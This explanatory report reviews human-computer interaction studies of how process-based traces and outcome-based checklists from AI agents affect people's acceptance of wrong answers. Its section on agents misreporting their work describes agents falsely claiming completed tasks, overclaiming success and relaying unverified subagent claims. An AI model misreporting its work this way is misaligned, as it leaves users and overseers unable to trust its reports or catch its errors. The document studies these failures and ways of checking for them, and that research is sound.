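# Process-based and outcome-based explanations of AI agents, and how they affect overreliance on wrong answers

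## Agents, their explanations and overreliance

An AI agent carries out requests made in ordinary language, working in several steps and using tools such as a web browser. People can do something else while an agent works, but they then have to accept or reject a result without having seen how it was produced. Developers therefore have agents explain themselves. A process-based explanation describes how the agent worked, while an outcome-based explanation describes whether and why the result meets the request. Researchers in human-computer interaction have begun to test whether either kind helps people catch wrong results or mainly persuades them to accept whatever the agent produces.

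In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent, how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family has two adults and two children, aged five and two, and expects to visit four times in a year. The agent had to find both sets of prices on the web, match them to the family and subtract one total from the other. It often went wrong, most commonly because it could not find the youth price and used an estimate. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can claim a different price. The aquarium's daily prices also changed from one date to the next.

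Some invented figures show how such an error reaches the user. Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the two-year-old enters free and a family membership costs $300. The agent cannot find the youth price and guesses $30, when the real price is $25. It reports a saving of $140, and the right answer is $120. A process-based explanation of the wrong answer might read:

1. Opened the aquarium's website and went to the ticket page.
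2. Worked out which tickets the family needs: two adult, one youth.
3. Calculated the cost of one visit ($110) and of four visits ($440).
4. Found the price of a family membership ($300).
5. Subtracted the membership from the daily tickets: $140 saved.

An outcome-based explanation of the same answer might read:

- Requirement: the total covers two adults and children aged five and two. Yes.
- Requirement: the total covers four visits. Yes.
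- Requirement: all prices come from the aquarium. Youth price not found.
- Assumption: a youth ticket costs $30.
- Assumption: the family does not live in Washington State.
- Assumption: tickets cost the same on all four days.

The steps are sensible, and nothing in them reveals that one number is a guess, whereas the list shows this clearly. But the example favors the list. The account of steps hides the guess because it is short, and a longer one would have mentioned the failed search for a youth price. The list could also have hidden the guess. If the agent had treated its estimate as a price it had found, the third requirement would be marked "yes" and the first assumption would be missing. Comparing the two forms therefore requires experiments on how people use displays of realistic length with realistic faults.

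### What agents show their users

An explanation can include several kinds of material. A plan lists the steps an agent intends to take, and some systems let the user edit it before the work starts. An action trace is a record of the agent's actions that the user can see afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use "trace" broadly, to cover the overview of planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries of groups of actions, citations and browser screenshots.

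A reasoning trace is the text that a language model produces as it works through a problem before answering. An action trace can include evidence of what the agent did, such as a screenshot of a ticket page it loaded, but a reasoning trace is more text from the same model. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite warnings from earlier research that such explanations may not match the process that produced the answer.

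An execution detail is a specific fact about one step that a user can check, such as the page the agent read, the filter it set or the value it found. "Looked up ticket prices" only describes a step, while "Read $40 beside 'Adult' on the ticket page for Saturday 14 March" gives details that a user can compare with the page. The aquarium error was in an execution detail. The plan was sound and the arithmetic was correct, but the agent took one number from the wrong place.

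Current products mostly show plans, progress and sources. ChatGPT Work, the agent that OpenAI launched in July 2026, breaks a project into smaller steps. Users can follow its progress, answer its questions, change its direction and approve important actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The agent can also operate its own browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users to follow this work in the conversation, check website addresses and screenshots, and check the result and its sources before relying on it. The agent asks for confirmation before it makes a payment or takes another step that would be hard to undo. ChatGPT's deep research feature, which compiles long cited reports, lets users edit its plan before the research begins and lists citations beside the finished report, according to MacRumors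 (2026), which drew partly on OpenAI's release notes.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, works similarly. Anthropic tells users to review Claude's approach and then let it run, while indicators show what it is doing at each step. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, users also see which files the agent opens, which tools it uses and which choices it makes. *The Claude Cowork product guide* mentions citations that lead back to the files and messages behind a result. Whether users see a plan first can depend on a setting. In one mode of Claude's browser extension, the agent writes a plan that names the websites it may visit, and the user approves it before the work starts. In the Cowork side panel, the agent presents no plan and asks for approval one action at a time.

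Microsoft is testing a single view of many agents' activity, which it says lets users track progress, review results and identify issues. Software developers can get much fuller records than ordinary users. The dashboard described in OpenAI's *Observability and usage* lists every turn of a session, every tool call and the subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do parts of the job.

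These products also change quickly. According to the AI Agent Index's catalogue entry *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent let users switch between a view of the model's reasoning and actions and a view of its virtual desktop. Its answers came with source links or screenshots. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page now directs users to ChatGPT Work.

All of this comes from companies' descriptions of features, which are not evidence that the features help users catch errors. The descriptions emphasize process, such as following progress, reviewing an approach and approving actions. Sources relate more closely to the result, but the user still has to work out which condition of the request each one supports. "Choices" could include an assumption like the $30 ticket, if the agent records it as a choice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* moves slightly toward outcomes, since its instructions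 for starting a task suggest that users supply review criteria along with the outcome they want. A user who does so has written something close to a list of requirements, but still has to review the result.

### From process to outcome

Process-based and outcome-based explanations are two ends of a range, and most real displays fall between them. They differ more in how they arrange facts than in which facts they contain. For example, "The agent estimated the youth price" can appear as the ninth action in a trace or as the first assumption in a list. A trace lists actions in the order they happened, so the reader has to work out which ones affect the answer. An outcome-based display is organised by the conditions of the request, so the reader starts with what has to be true and then looks for the evidence. An answer alone, even a confidently worded one, is neither kind of explanation.

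The terms "requirement" and "assumption" belong to outcome-based explanations. A requirement is a condition that must hold for the result to be correct. In an example from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a search for a Friday train fare has to be set to Friday. Requirements follow from the request, so someone can write them down before the agent starts. An assumption is a choice the agent made that the request left open and that affects the result. Assumptions are harder to list in advance, because many come up only when the agent reaches a website that has, for example, a tick box for state residents or a calendar of varying prices.

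The same researchers built three summaries, ranging from process-based to outcome-based. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, one was a short justification with citations and some account of the process, and one was a checklist of requirements with a list of assumptions. Participants needed some understanding of the process to interpret a result, but those who accepted wrong answers often justified doing so by saying that the process looked reasonable.

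In model training, "process-based" and "outcome-based" describe whether a model is rewarded for good intermediate steps or only for a correct final result. Neither choice determines what a user sees. Research on users applies similar terms to the person's work rather than the agent's. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a measure "outcome-oriented" if it looks at people's finished work and "process-oriented" if it looks at their clicks, scrolling and copying while they work.

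### Overreliance, trust and confidence

In these experiments, overreliance means accepting an AI result that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition, which also includes handing a task to a system when that is undesirable, regardless of what the system produces. Under both definitions, overreliance is a behavior, so lawyers who filed a court brief with six non-existent cases, an incident the paper cites, overrelied on a language model regardless of how they felt about it.

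Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something because one expects it to do well. It makes reliance more likely, but people can have one without the other. A parent who thinks little of the agent may accept the $140 because the children are waiting in the car, while another who thinks highly of it may still check the youth price. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the other reasons people rely on a system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Higher trust ratings after an explanation therefore do not show whether people have become better at spotting errors.

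An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that people can doubt a false statement and still use it. The researchers had 77 participants complete quizzes, summaries and travel plans with the help of a chatbot, and inserted plausible false statements into its answers. They measured overreliance by how far those statements influenced the work that participants handed in. Some participants who relied too much hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then adopted the statement anyway. If asked about their trust when they hesitated, these participants might have expressed healthy scepticism, but their finished work would still have contained the error.

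A third concept is confidence in one's own judgment. Trust concerns the agent, while this confidence concerns the person's verdict on the agent's work. A reader can be very confident whether they accept or reject the $140. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants whether a result was correct and, separately, how confident they were in that answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. With both answers, researchers can detect a display that makes people more confident without much changing their verdicts. That added confidence is a harm in its own right if it stops people from checking further, although researchers cannot tell from the rating whether it does.

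The opposite failure is underreliance, the rejection of a correct result. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute it to causes including people's overestimation of their own abilities, distrust left over from a system's past errors, and general discomfort with automation. With an agent, underreliance usually wastes work, since the user repeats by hand a task that the agent had already done properly. It matters for the design of explanations because making people reject everything would also end overreliance. A useful explanation must reduce acceptance of wrong results without much reducing acceptance of correct ones.

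### Counting accepted answers

Three figures measure this. Wrong-answer acceptance, the share of wrong results that people judge correct, measures overreliance directly. Right-answer acceptance is the share of correct results that people judge correct, and a low value indicates underreliance. Discrimination is right-answer acceptance minus wrong-answer acceptance, in percentage points. It is zero for someone who accepts everything or nothing, and zero on average for someone who tosses a coin.

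In an invented experiment, people judge 20 answers, 10 right and 10 wrong. With no explanation, they accept 7 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, so right-answer acceptance is 70%, wrong-answer acceptance is 60% and discrimination is 10 points. They correctly accept 7 answers and correctly reject 4, so their overall accuracy, the share of all 20 answers they judge correctly, is 55%. The table adds three explanations with different effects.

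| What the explanation does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 points | 55% |
| Helps people confirm right answers | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 30 points | 65% |
| Helps people catch wrong answers | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 30 points | 65% |
| Makes every answer more persuasive | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 points | 55% |

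Overall accuracy does not show whether an explanation protects people against wrong answers. The explanation that helps people confirm right answers raises accuracy by ten points, as much as the one that helps them catch wrong answers, but people still accept wrong answers as often as before. Discrimination does not distinguish these two explanations either, so it must be used alongside the acceptance rates and cannot replace them. The explanation that makes every answer more persuasive leaves accuracy unchanged, even though people accept two more wrong answers out of ten.

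Accuracy also depends on how often the agent is right. Write *p* for the share of the agent's answers that are correct, *R* for right-answer acceptance and *W* for wrong-answer acceptance. Then

accuracy = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *W*).

Experimenters often make about half of the answers wrong, because otherwise they would have few errors to study. If the agent in everyday use were right nine times in ten and people's acceptance rates stayed the same, accuracy would be 67% without an explanation, 83% with the explanation that makes every answer more persuasive, and 69% with the one that helps people catch wrong answers. However, people would accept a wrong answer in 8 of every 100 tasks with the persuasive explanation, compared with 4 with the other. Which explanation is preferable depends on how serious an error would be. The persuasive one might be acceptable for aquarium tickets, since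 it spares people a good deal of needless checking, but not for a tax return.

Much of the research nevertheless reports accuracy. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 experiments they reviewed measured the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance. They also report a criticism of acceptance rates, which do not distinguish people who recognised that the AI's answer was right from people who already had the same answer. Most of the experiments deal with this by having people give their own answer first and then letting them revise it after they see the AI's. This method suits agents poorly, because someone who has already worked out the saving on the passes has little use for an agent that does it, and few users would do the whole task first in order to judge the result.

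Researchers can calculate all of these figures only if someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. In the aquarium example, they have to specify a residency and a day of the week before they can judge an answer correct. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the output of language models is often partly correct or a matter of opinion. Experiments therefore favour questions with one correct answer, a narrower range of tasks than people give agents.

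An effect size expresses how large a difference is on a scale that allows comparison across measures. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treat a *g* of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. If the interval runs from well below zero to well above it, the effect could go in either direction. Each of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve participants, and samples that small tend to produce wide intervals.

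In a Wizard-of-Oz study, people prepare by hand what a finished system would generate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made the explanations for their second and third studies this way. They followed the agent's trace even where it was false, so any requirement recorded there as met also appeared as met in the checklist. Participants therefore saw carefully written lists that could still repeat the agent's mistakes. A model writing such lists itself might add more mistakes.

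## What people miss when they read an agent's full action trace

In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people an unmodified version of Magentic-UI, which produced its own explanations. The twelve participants were employees of a large technology firm who knew about agents but had never used this one. In a one-hour session, each watched a demonstration, tried a practice task and then ran three set tasks at the same time, so that the researchers could see how people review work they have not been watching. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown in an online cart, to save the names and links of every tuna appetizer on the website JustOneCookbook in an alphabetical file, and to answer the question about the Seattle Aquarium.

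Magentic-UI has two panels. One shows the request, the planned steps, a description of each action, and then the final answer with a summary of the process. If the user collapses a step, a short summary replaces its list of actions. The other panel shows the agent's browser live and keeps screenshots taken at regular intervals. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. Users can also edit the plan, take over the browser, send the agent messages, and approve or refuse irreversible actions. Participants therefore had a very full process-based explanation.

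The researchers counted an attempt as wrong if the person and the agent together ended with a wrong result. Because participants could change the plan or try again, the researchers adjusted what counted as correct to match. They also accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else. The counts below exclude attempts that timed out or had technical faults.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results | Main error |
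|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza order | 9 | 1 | The cart lacked an item that the log listed |
| Recipe list | 10 | 5 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent estimated the youth price |

Even with the full trace available, participants ended up with a wrong result in 16 of the 31 attempts. Some had noticed an error but could not repair it, so not all 16 were cases of accepting a wrong answer. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the trace helped or hurt.

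### A guessed price and a missing item

In six of the aquarium runs, the agent estimated the youth price. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Someone who spots the estimate knows that one number is unreliable, but still needs the real price, which the agent has failed to find. The total also depended on the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington State, which only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

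A more careful reader might have caught the estimated price, but reading the log more carefully could not have revealed the pizza error. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, which made three items. The log listed all three as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log would have looked the same if the agent had succeeded, so the participant needed to look at the cart to catch the error. A summary based on that log, whether of steps or of requirements, would have repeated the error.

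### How people checked

Four of the twelve participants focused on the final result rather than the trace. Another four checked the details only when something in the output looked unlikely or wrong. This is a sensible way to save time, and it works for errors that look strange, such as a claim that passes would save a parent $14,000. But the $140 saving in the invented aquarium example doesn't look wrong, so a person who checks only when something does would never open the trace that contains the guess.

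Participants who were suspicious of the agent did not always check its work. Three raised concerns about what it was doing but decided not to verify it. One of them saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said that this defeated the point, but trusted the result anyway.

The length of the traces made checking harder. Nine participants complained that the text, screenshots or plans were wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to meaningful stages of the task. Eight wanted to do other things while the agent worked, mostly because it was slow. They would then have to return to a long record of events they had not seen, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Summaries and screenshots helped some people find their place again, and several asked for highlights on the screenshots to show where to look.

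Checking a trace is slow even for people who have nothing else to do and already know that something went wrong. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) gave each of six people three screen recordings of web tasks that an agent had failed, along with the list of steps it had followed, and asked them to work out what had happened. They all found problems, but they spent about five minutes per recording and were still unsure of some causes. The agent's own runs of these tasks lasted between 46 seconds and 2 minutes 38 seconds on average. The participants repeatedly paused and replayed the videos to find small mistakes, such as a filter that the agent had not applied. The paper also describes an agent that tried to add adults to a hotel booking by pressing the "+" button beside "children."

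*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) observed 31 people who had never used an agent as they tried two commercial ones, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, on tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. All of them worked at large companies and had experience with AI. Some ignored pages of logs and judged only the finished product. Others wanted to follow the work but could not, because the important steps were buried in paragraphs of identically formatted text that moved past too quickly. One participant saw entries such as "clicking element" and could not tell whether they were jargon or a sign that the agent was malfunctioning. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error. When Operator froze without a message, many users did not notice the error, and some blamed their own computer or instructions. OpenAI has since replaced Operator, so these faults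 may be gone, but people reading a fast and unfamiliar log would have similar trouble with a newer agent.

### Changing ideas of a correct result

Checking also requires a clear idea of what the result should be, and participants in the study of Magentic-UI often developed that idea during the task. Five changed their goal after seeing partial or complete results, for example by adding dishes to the order once they saw the menu. Another decided to compare several vendors when the main restaurant's website had technical problems. In such cases, a list of requirements written at the start would have been out of date by the end.

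Some participants also accepted results that they knew were incomplete. The recipe request asked for all the tuna appetizers, and only one of the ten attempts produced a correct list. Five lists were wrong, and three were incomplete but reasonable because the agent had taken a route that the researchers had not expected. One participant received five of the six relevant recipes, noticed the gap and decided that five were "probably good enough." Counting every accepted error as overreliance would include this person, although they had noticed the error and made a reasonable decision. To measure overreliance, researchers therefore need to know whether people missed an error or knowingly accepted it.

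The aquarium question had several defensible answers. Three participants noticed that ticket prices varied by day. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices. Suppose that, in the invented example, each paid ticket costs $5 more at weekends. The family would save $120 on four weekday visits, $180 on four weekend visits, or about $137 on four visits at the week's average price. A trace can show which price the agent used, but the family has to decide which one suits its plans.

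The agent tended to take whatever answer was easiest to reach. In other tests, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that it consistently treated users as Washington residents for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. It consistently treated them as non-residents for the aquarium, where visitors must tick a box to claim residency, even though nothing about the user had changed. The researchers concluded that agents should make such choices more visible without asking about every one, so they included assumptions in one of the three shorter displays they tested next.

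### When agents misreport their own work

Other researchers have found many cases like the pizza log. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures that users have described, includes 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misstated what it had done. In one, an agent that was supposed to update 15 files reported success, but the user later discovered that one file had not changed.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior. That is a share of the problems the analysts found, not of all sessions. The counts of false reports and of misaligned episodes also both depend on someone noticing the error. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the analysis identified false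 reports when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had said, so it would have missed a case like that of the participant who believed the pizza log.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing an agent's claims with the final state of the system it worked on. *CURA* (2026) reports this comparison for two agents that attempted the same 361 computer tasks. The stronger agent claimed to have completed 331 tasks, and 64 of those claims were false. The weaker agent claimed to have completed 214, and 118 of those claims were false. The weaker agent admitted failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did. *CURA* attributes the lack of admissions to greater capability, but a comparison of two agents cannot establish that, since they may differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, users of the stronger agent could not take the absence of a reported failure as a sign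 of success.

AI developers check whether recent models falsely claim to have completed tasks. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic scores this behavior in the system cards (safety and capability reports) for its Claude 5 models. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaimed success among the misaligned behaviors found in coding work.

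*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* points out that an agent may finish a task properly and still misdescribe what it saw or what a file contains. Confirming the result therefore doesn't confirm the explanation, which might mislead the user later when they decide how far to trust the agent or what to do next. Users can at least check a claim about actions against an outside record, such as the contents of a cart. It is much harder to check whether a reasoning trace reflects how a model reached its answer.

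### Checking reports against what changed

Software can make this comparison before the user sees the result. Liu, Sra and colleagues built a system that runs a task several times and uses the failures to write checks for later runs. For example, after the agent enters a value in a form, a check might require the field to show exactly that value. The system takes a screenshot, and a language model judges whether the page meets the condition. If the page doesn't, the agent retries the step up to three times, using methods that worked in earlier runs. If the retries fail, the system tells the user where the problem occurred and what the agent did.

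The researchers tested this with nine people, four of whom had taken part in their earlier study. Each examined recordings of an agent working with these checks, with an ordinary plan, or with only the request. One participant complained that the agent often claimed success when it had failed if it worked without the checks. Seven of the nine said the messages from the version with checks helped them understand the agent's actions and problems, and five said the same of the version with an ordinary plan. One participant said the checks showed where errors were likely, so people would not have to watch everything.

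These ratings do not show that people caught more wrong results, because the study did not score their verdicts. The agent also succeeded more often with the checks, so participants were partly rating a better agent. A language model that reads screenshots can also make mistakes. The same model, when used to judge whether whole tasks had succeeded, agreed with a human rater in 35 of 45 cases. Still, this kind of check would address the pizza error directly by comparing the claim of three items with the actual cart.

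An agent that works on a user's own computer can also leave behind changes unrelated to the result the user requested. In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, edit files and install software. Some had used it or a similar system, and others had only considered using one or heard of them. Participants were often unsure whether they could tell what the agent had changed, or whether removing it would remove everything it had installed. They wanted a way to inspect its work afterwards as well as warnings beforehand. One asked for "a summary of what is still there now" rather than only a log of past events.

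Peng and Li then designed a mock-up called AgentTrace. It shows a timeline of the agent's actions, the files and services it touched, its permissions, what prompted each action and which changes remained. They tested it with 12 other people, who reviewed three scenarios with AgentTrace and with a chat summary and simplified log. In one scenario, the agent got a software project running but also edited settings that affected the rest of the computer.

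With AgentTrace, participants answered 84.7% of factual questions about the agent's actions correctly, compared with 61.3% with the summary and log. They found an average of 3.8 out of 5 risky actions, compared with 2.1, and gave more specific answers about what they would inspect or undo. With the summary and log, they often understood that the task had succeeded but missed background changes, such as a program the agent had left running.

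This result for a detailed trace is much better than Magentic-UI's, but participants in the two studies had different tasks. Those using AgentTrace had to identify what an agent had done, while those using Magentic-UI had to end up with a correct answer to a request. AgentTrace also grouped the information by the questions a user might ask, and its list of lasting changes describes an outcome as much as a process. The study does not show which of AgentTrace's five views produced the improvement.

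The test had other weaknesses. Participants saw each scenario with both displays, so they could carry knowledge from one to the other, although the researchers varied the order. The score for risky actions counted how many planted problems people found, with no reported penalty for flagging harmless actions. Participants' confidence in their ability to judge safety rose from 3.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, but the researchers did not compare that confidence with participants' accuracy on each judgment. The researchers also wrote the scenarios and traces themselves, so participants never had to deal with a false record. A working version would need to take its list of changes from the computer's own records, since a list based on the agent's account could repeat the kind of error in the pizza log.

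## Flowchart, cited summary and requirements checklist compared

Most of the steps in an agent's trace aren't needed to check its answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled the steps in 96 runs by web agents. An average run had about twelve steps, and people needed only three of them to check the answer. The rest were mostly failed attempts, page loading and abandoned searches. A summary could therefore be much shorter than the traces that people struggled to read in the study of Magentic-UI, but its designer has to decide what to keep and how to arrange it.

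In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary: the process-based Flowchart, the outcome-based Specification, and the Citation summary, which is partly both. Participants caught the most wrong results with the Specification and the fewest with the Flowchart. The summaries differed in both the information they contained and how they arranged it, and either difference could explain the result.

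### Three summaries of one answer

The paper illustrates all three designs with the Seattle Aquarium question. The invented answer, in which the agent guesses a youth price of $30 and reports a saving of $140, shows how they differ.

The Flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. In the aquarium example, the boxes might read "find daily ticket prices," "add up four visits," "find membership price" and "subtract," followed by the answer. A frame surrounds actions that the agent repeated, such as looking up the reviews of six hikes. Clicking certain boxes opens the matching screenshots.

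The Citation summary is a short text that gives the answer, justifies it and outlines the process. It might read: "The family would save $140. Four visits with daily tickets cost $440, based on prices from the Seattle Aquarium's website, and a family membership costs $300." Clicking on the underlined names and descriptions of actions opens screenshots.

The Specification consists of two lists. The first is a checklist of requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent met and an empty box beside each one it did not meet or got wrong. The second list contains assumptions. For the aquarium, the requirement that all prices come from the aquarium would have an empty box, and the assumptions would include the $30 ticket. One assumption in the paper is that a family buying a museum membership does not want to bring guests.

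Only the Specification shows the guess here, although a box in the Flowchart or a sentence in the Citation summary could also mention it. The Specification has a place for this kind of information, so whoever prepares one is more likely to include the guess.

In all three designs, the researchers highlighted the relevant parts of the screenshots in yellow. When the agent had captured a page before it loaded, or had quoted text without scrolling to it, they took a better screenshot themselves. The full Magentic-UI trace was always available beside the summary.

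### How often people caught wrong results

The twelve participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. Eight had taken part in the first study. The researchers asked them all to imagine returning to a task they had given the agent earlier. Each person used all three designs, in random order, and tried an example of each before starting. They then judged three results per design, two wrong and one correct.

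The questions came from AssistantBench, a collection of time-consuming web questions with known answers. One was which paintball places in Cologne are within a ten-minute walk of a karting track. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants judged whether each result was correct by answering "yes," "no" or "insufficient information to confirm," and then gave their reasons.

| Design | Accurate judgments of wrong results | Accurate judgments of correct results | Average time per result |
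|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39.13%) | 11 of 12 (91.67%) | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52.17%) | 10 of 12 (83.33%) | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65.22%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8 min 45 s |

The counts can be calculated from the percentages the paper reports. Twelve people judging two wrong results each should produce 24 judgments per design, but the percentages fit only a total of 23, so one judgment seems to be missing from each design.

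The Flowchart and the Specification differ by six judgments on wrong results. According to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 14% of the time if the two designs worked equally well and all 46 judgments were independent. The judgments were not independent, because each person made several and each design had only two wrong results, so the real uncertainty is greater.

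The percentages also differ slightly from acceptance rates because "insufficient information" counted as an accurate response to some questions. The researchers realised during the study that this response was reasonable for several questions, and the first author decided before the analysis where it would count as accurate. It counted for both wrong results under the Citation summary, but for only one of the two under the Flowchart and one of the two under the Specification. This more lenient scoring may explain some of the Citation summary's three-judgment lead over the Flowchart.

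With the Citation summary, every inaccurate judgment of a wrong result was a "yes," so wrong-answer acceptance was 11 of 23, or 48%. With the other designs, some inaccurate judgments may have been "insufficient information," so wrong-answer acceptance was at most 61% for the Flowchart and at most 35% for the Specification. For the correct results, only the Flowchart's question allowed "insufficient information," so some of its 11 accurate judgments may have come from people who did not accept the answer. Discrimination was about 36 points with the Citation summary and at least 65 with the Specification, but is uncertain for the Flowchart. All of these figures rely on a single correct result per design.

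All twelve participants also ranked the three designs and the full Magentic-UI trace by preference, and eight ranked them by how much they expected each to help with checking. A lower number is better.

| Display | Average rank for preference | Average rank for expected help with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Citation | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Specification | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Full trace | 3.00 | 2.00 |

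Participants disagreed strongly, which the averages don't show. Five liked the Specification best and two liked it least. Their expectations are a poor guide to what would help them. They expected the full trace to help most with checking because of its detail, even though it was their least preferred display and people in the first study had missed errors with it.

None of the designs clearly saved time over doing the task by hand. Before reviewing each result, participants estimated how long the task would take them on their own, and the average estimates for the three designs ranged from 7.1 to 7.7 minutes. Reviewing a result with the Specification took longer. The comparison is rough because the review times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons, and the estimate scale stopped at "10+" minutes. Still, someone who had to spend nearly nine minutes checking each result might reasonably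 stop checking.

### When a reasonable process counts as proof

Half of the participants explained at least one mistaken "yes" by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. Another believed the answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." These participants compared the agent's steps with those they would have taken and treated a match as evidence that the answer was right.

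Users can spot a bad plan by comparing the agent's steps with the ones they would have taken. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant noticed that the agent had no step for checking each review to see whether its writer had a child, and correctly rejected the answer. Another participant said they would double-check if the agent took a different path from the one they would have chosen. But comparing steps won't expose the error when the agent chooses the right steps and carries one out badly.

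In one task that Zhang and colleagues describe, a user asks an agent for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent opens the right website, enters a location, applies the student filter and sorts the results by price. These are sensible steps, but the location it enters is Highland Park, a different city. A flowchart with a box labelled "search for location" would look the same for either city, so only the execution detail would reveal the error.

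Agents often fail to carry out a good plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) gave agents plans based on expert annotations of what each task required, so that any failure would come from carrying out the plan. An agent completed every part of the plan in only 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. When the agent wrote its own plans in ordinary language, they omitted only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans. These results show that agents can produce plans that look right far more often than they complete the task. The agents used small, cheap models, so the rates do not describe the best current agents, and success was judged by a language model.

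Sensible steps are weak evidence that an answer is right when wrong answers usually have them too. As an invented example, suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that the steps look sensible for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing sensible steps should then raise a person's estimate that the answer is right from 50% to only 54%. Suppose instead that the person compares every number in the answer with the page it came from, and that all the numbers match for 95% of the right answers but only 10% of the wrong ones. If they all match, the estimate should rise to 90%. In general, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more common a feature is among right answers than among wrong ones.

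An agent can also carry out its steps properly and still fail because of something outside its control. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built software that scores an agent's process and outcome separately. If an agent finds the right product but cannot put it in the cart because the website requires a login, it gets full marks for process even though the user doesn't get the product. The software rated the process successful in 63.5% of 597 tasks attempted by an agent based on GPT-5, and the outcome successful in 39.9%. By these scores, the agent followed a good process without achieving the user's goal in at least 23.6% of the tasks. The software makes mistakes, but it agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with each other.

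#### Evidence that nobody examines

Four participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted wrong results because the summary contained evidence. One said they could see the information they would have relied on themselves, and another said there was evidence for every criterion they could think of. Five did not open all the screenshots when several supported the same point, and six believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

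Other research has found similar behavior. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks, could over-trust wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualizations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree more with an AI's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. A screenshot can make an answer seem better supported before anyone reads it. Experiments on citing sources examine this problem more directly.

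Zhang and colleagues tried to get people to examine the evidence by letting them interact with it. Their system, HANSEL, selects the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them as live pages with the agent's searches and filters in place. In the Detroit example, the user would see "Highland Park" in the search box and could correct it. Fourteen people used HANSEL for half their tasks and an ordinary display of the answer with source links for the other half. They could see the agent's steps in both cases.

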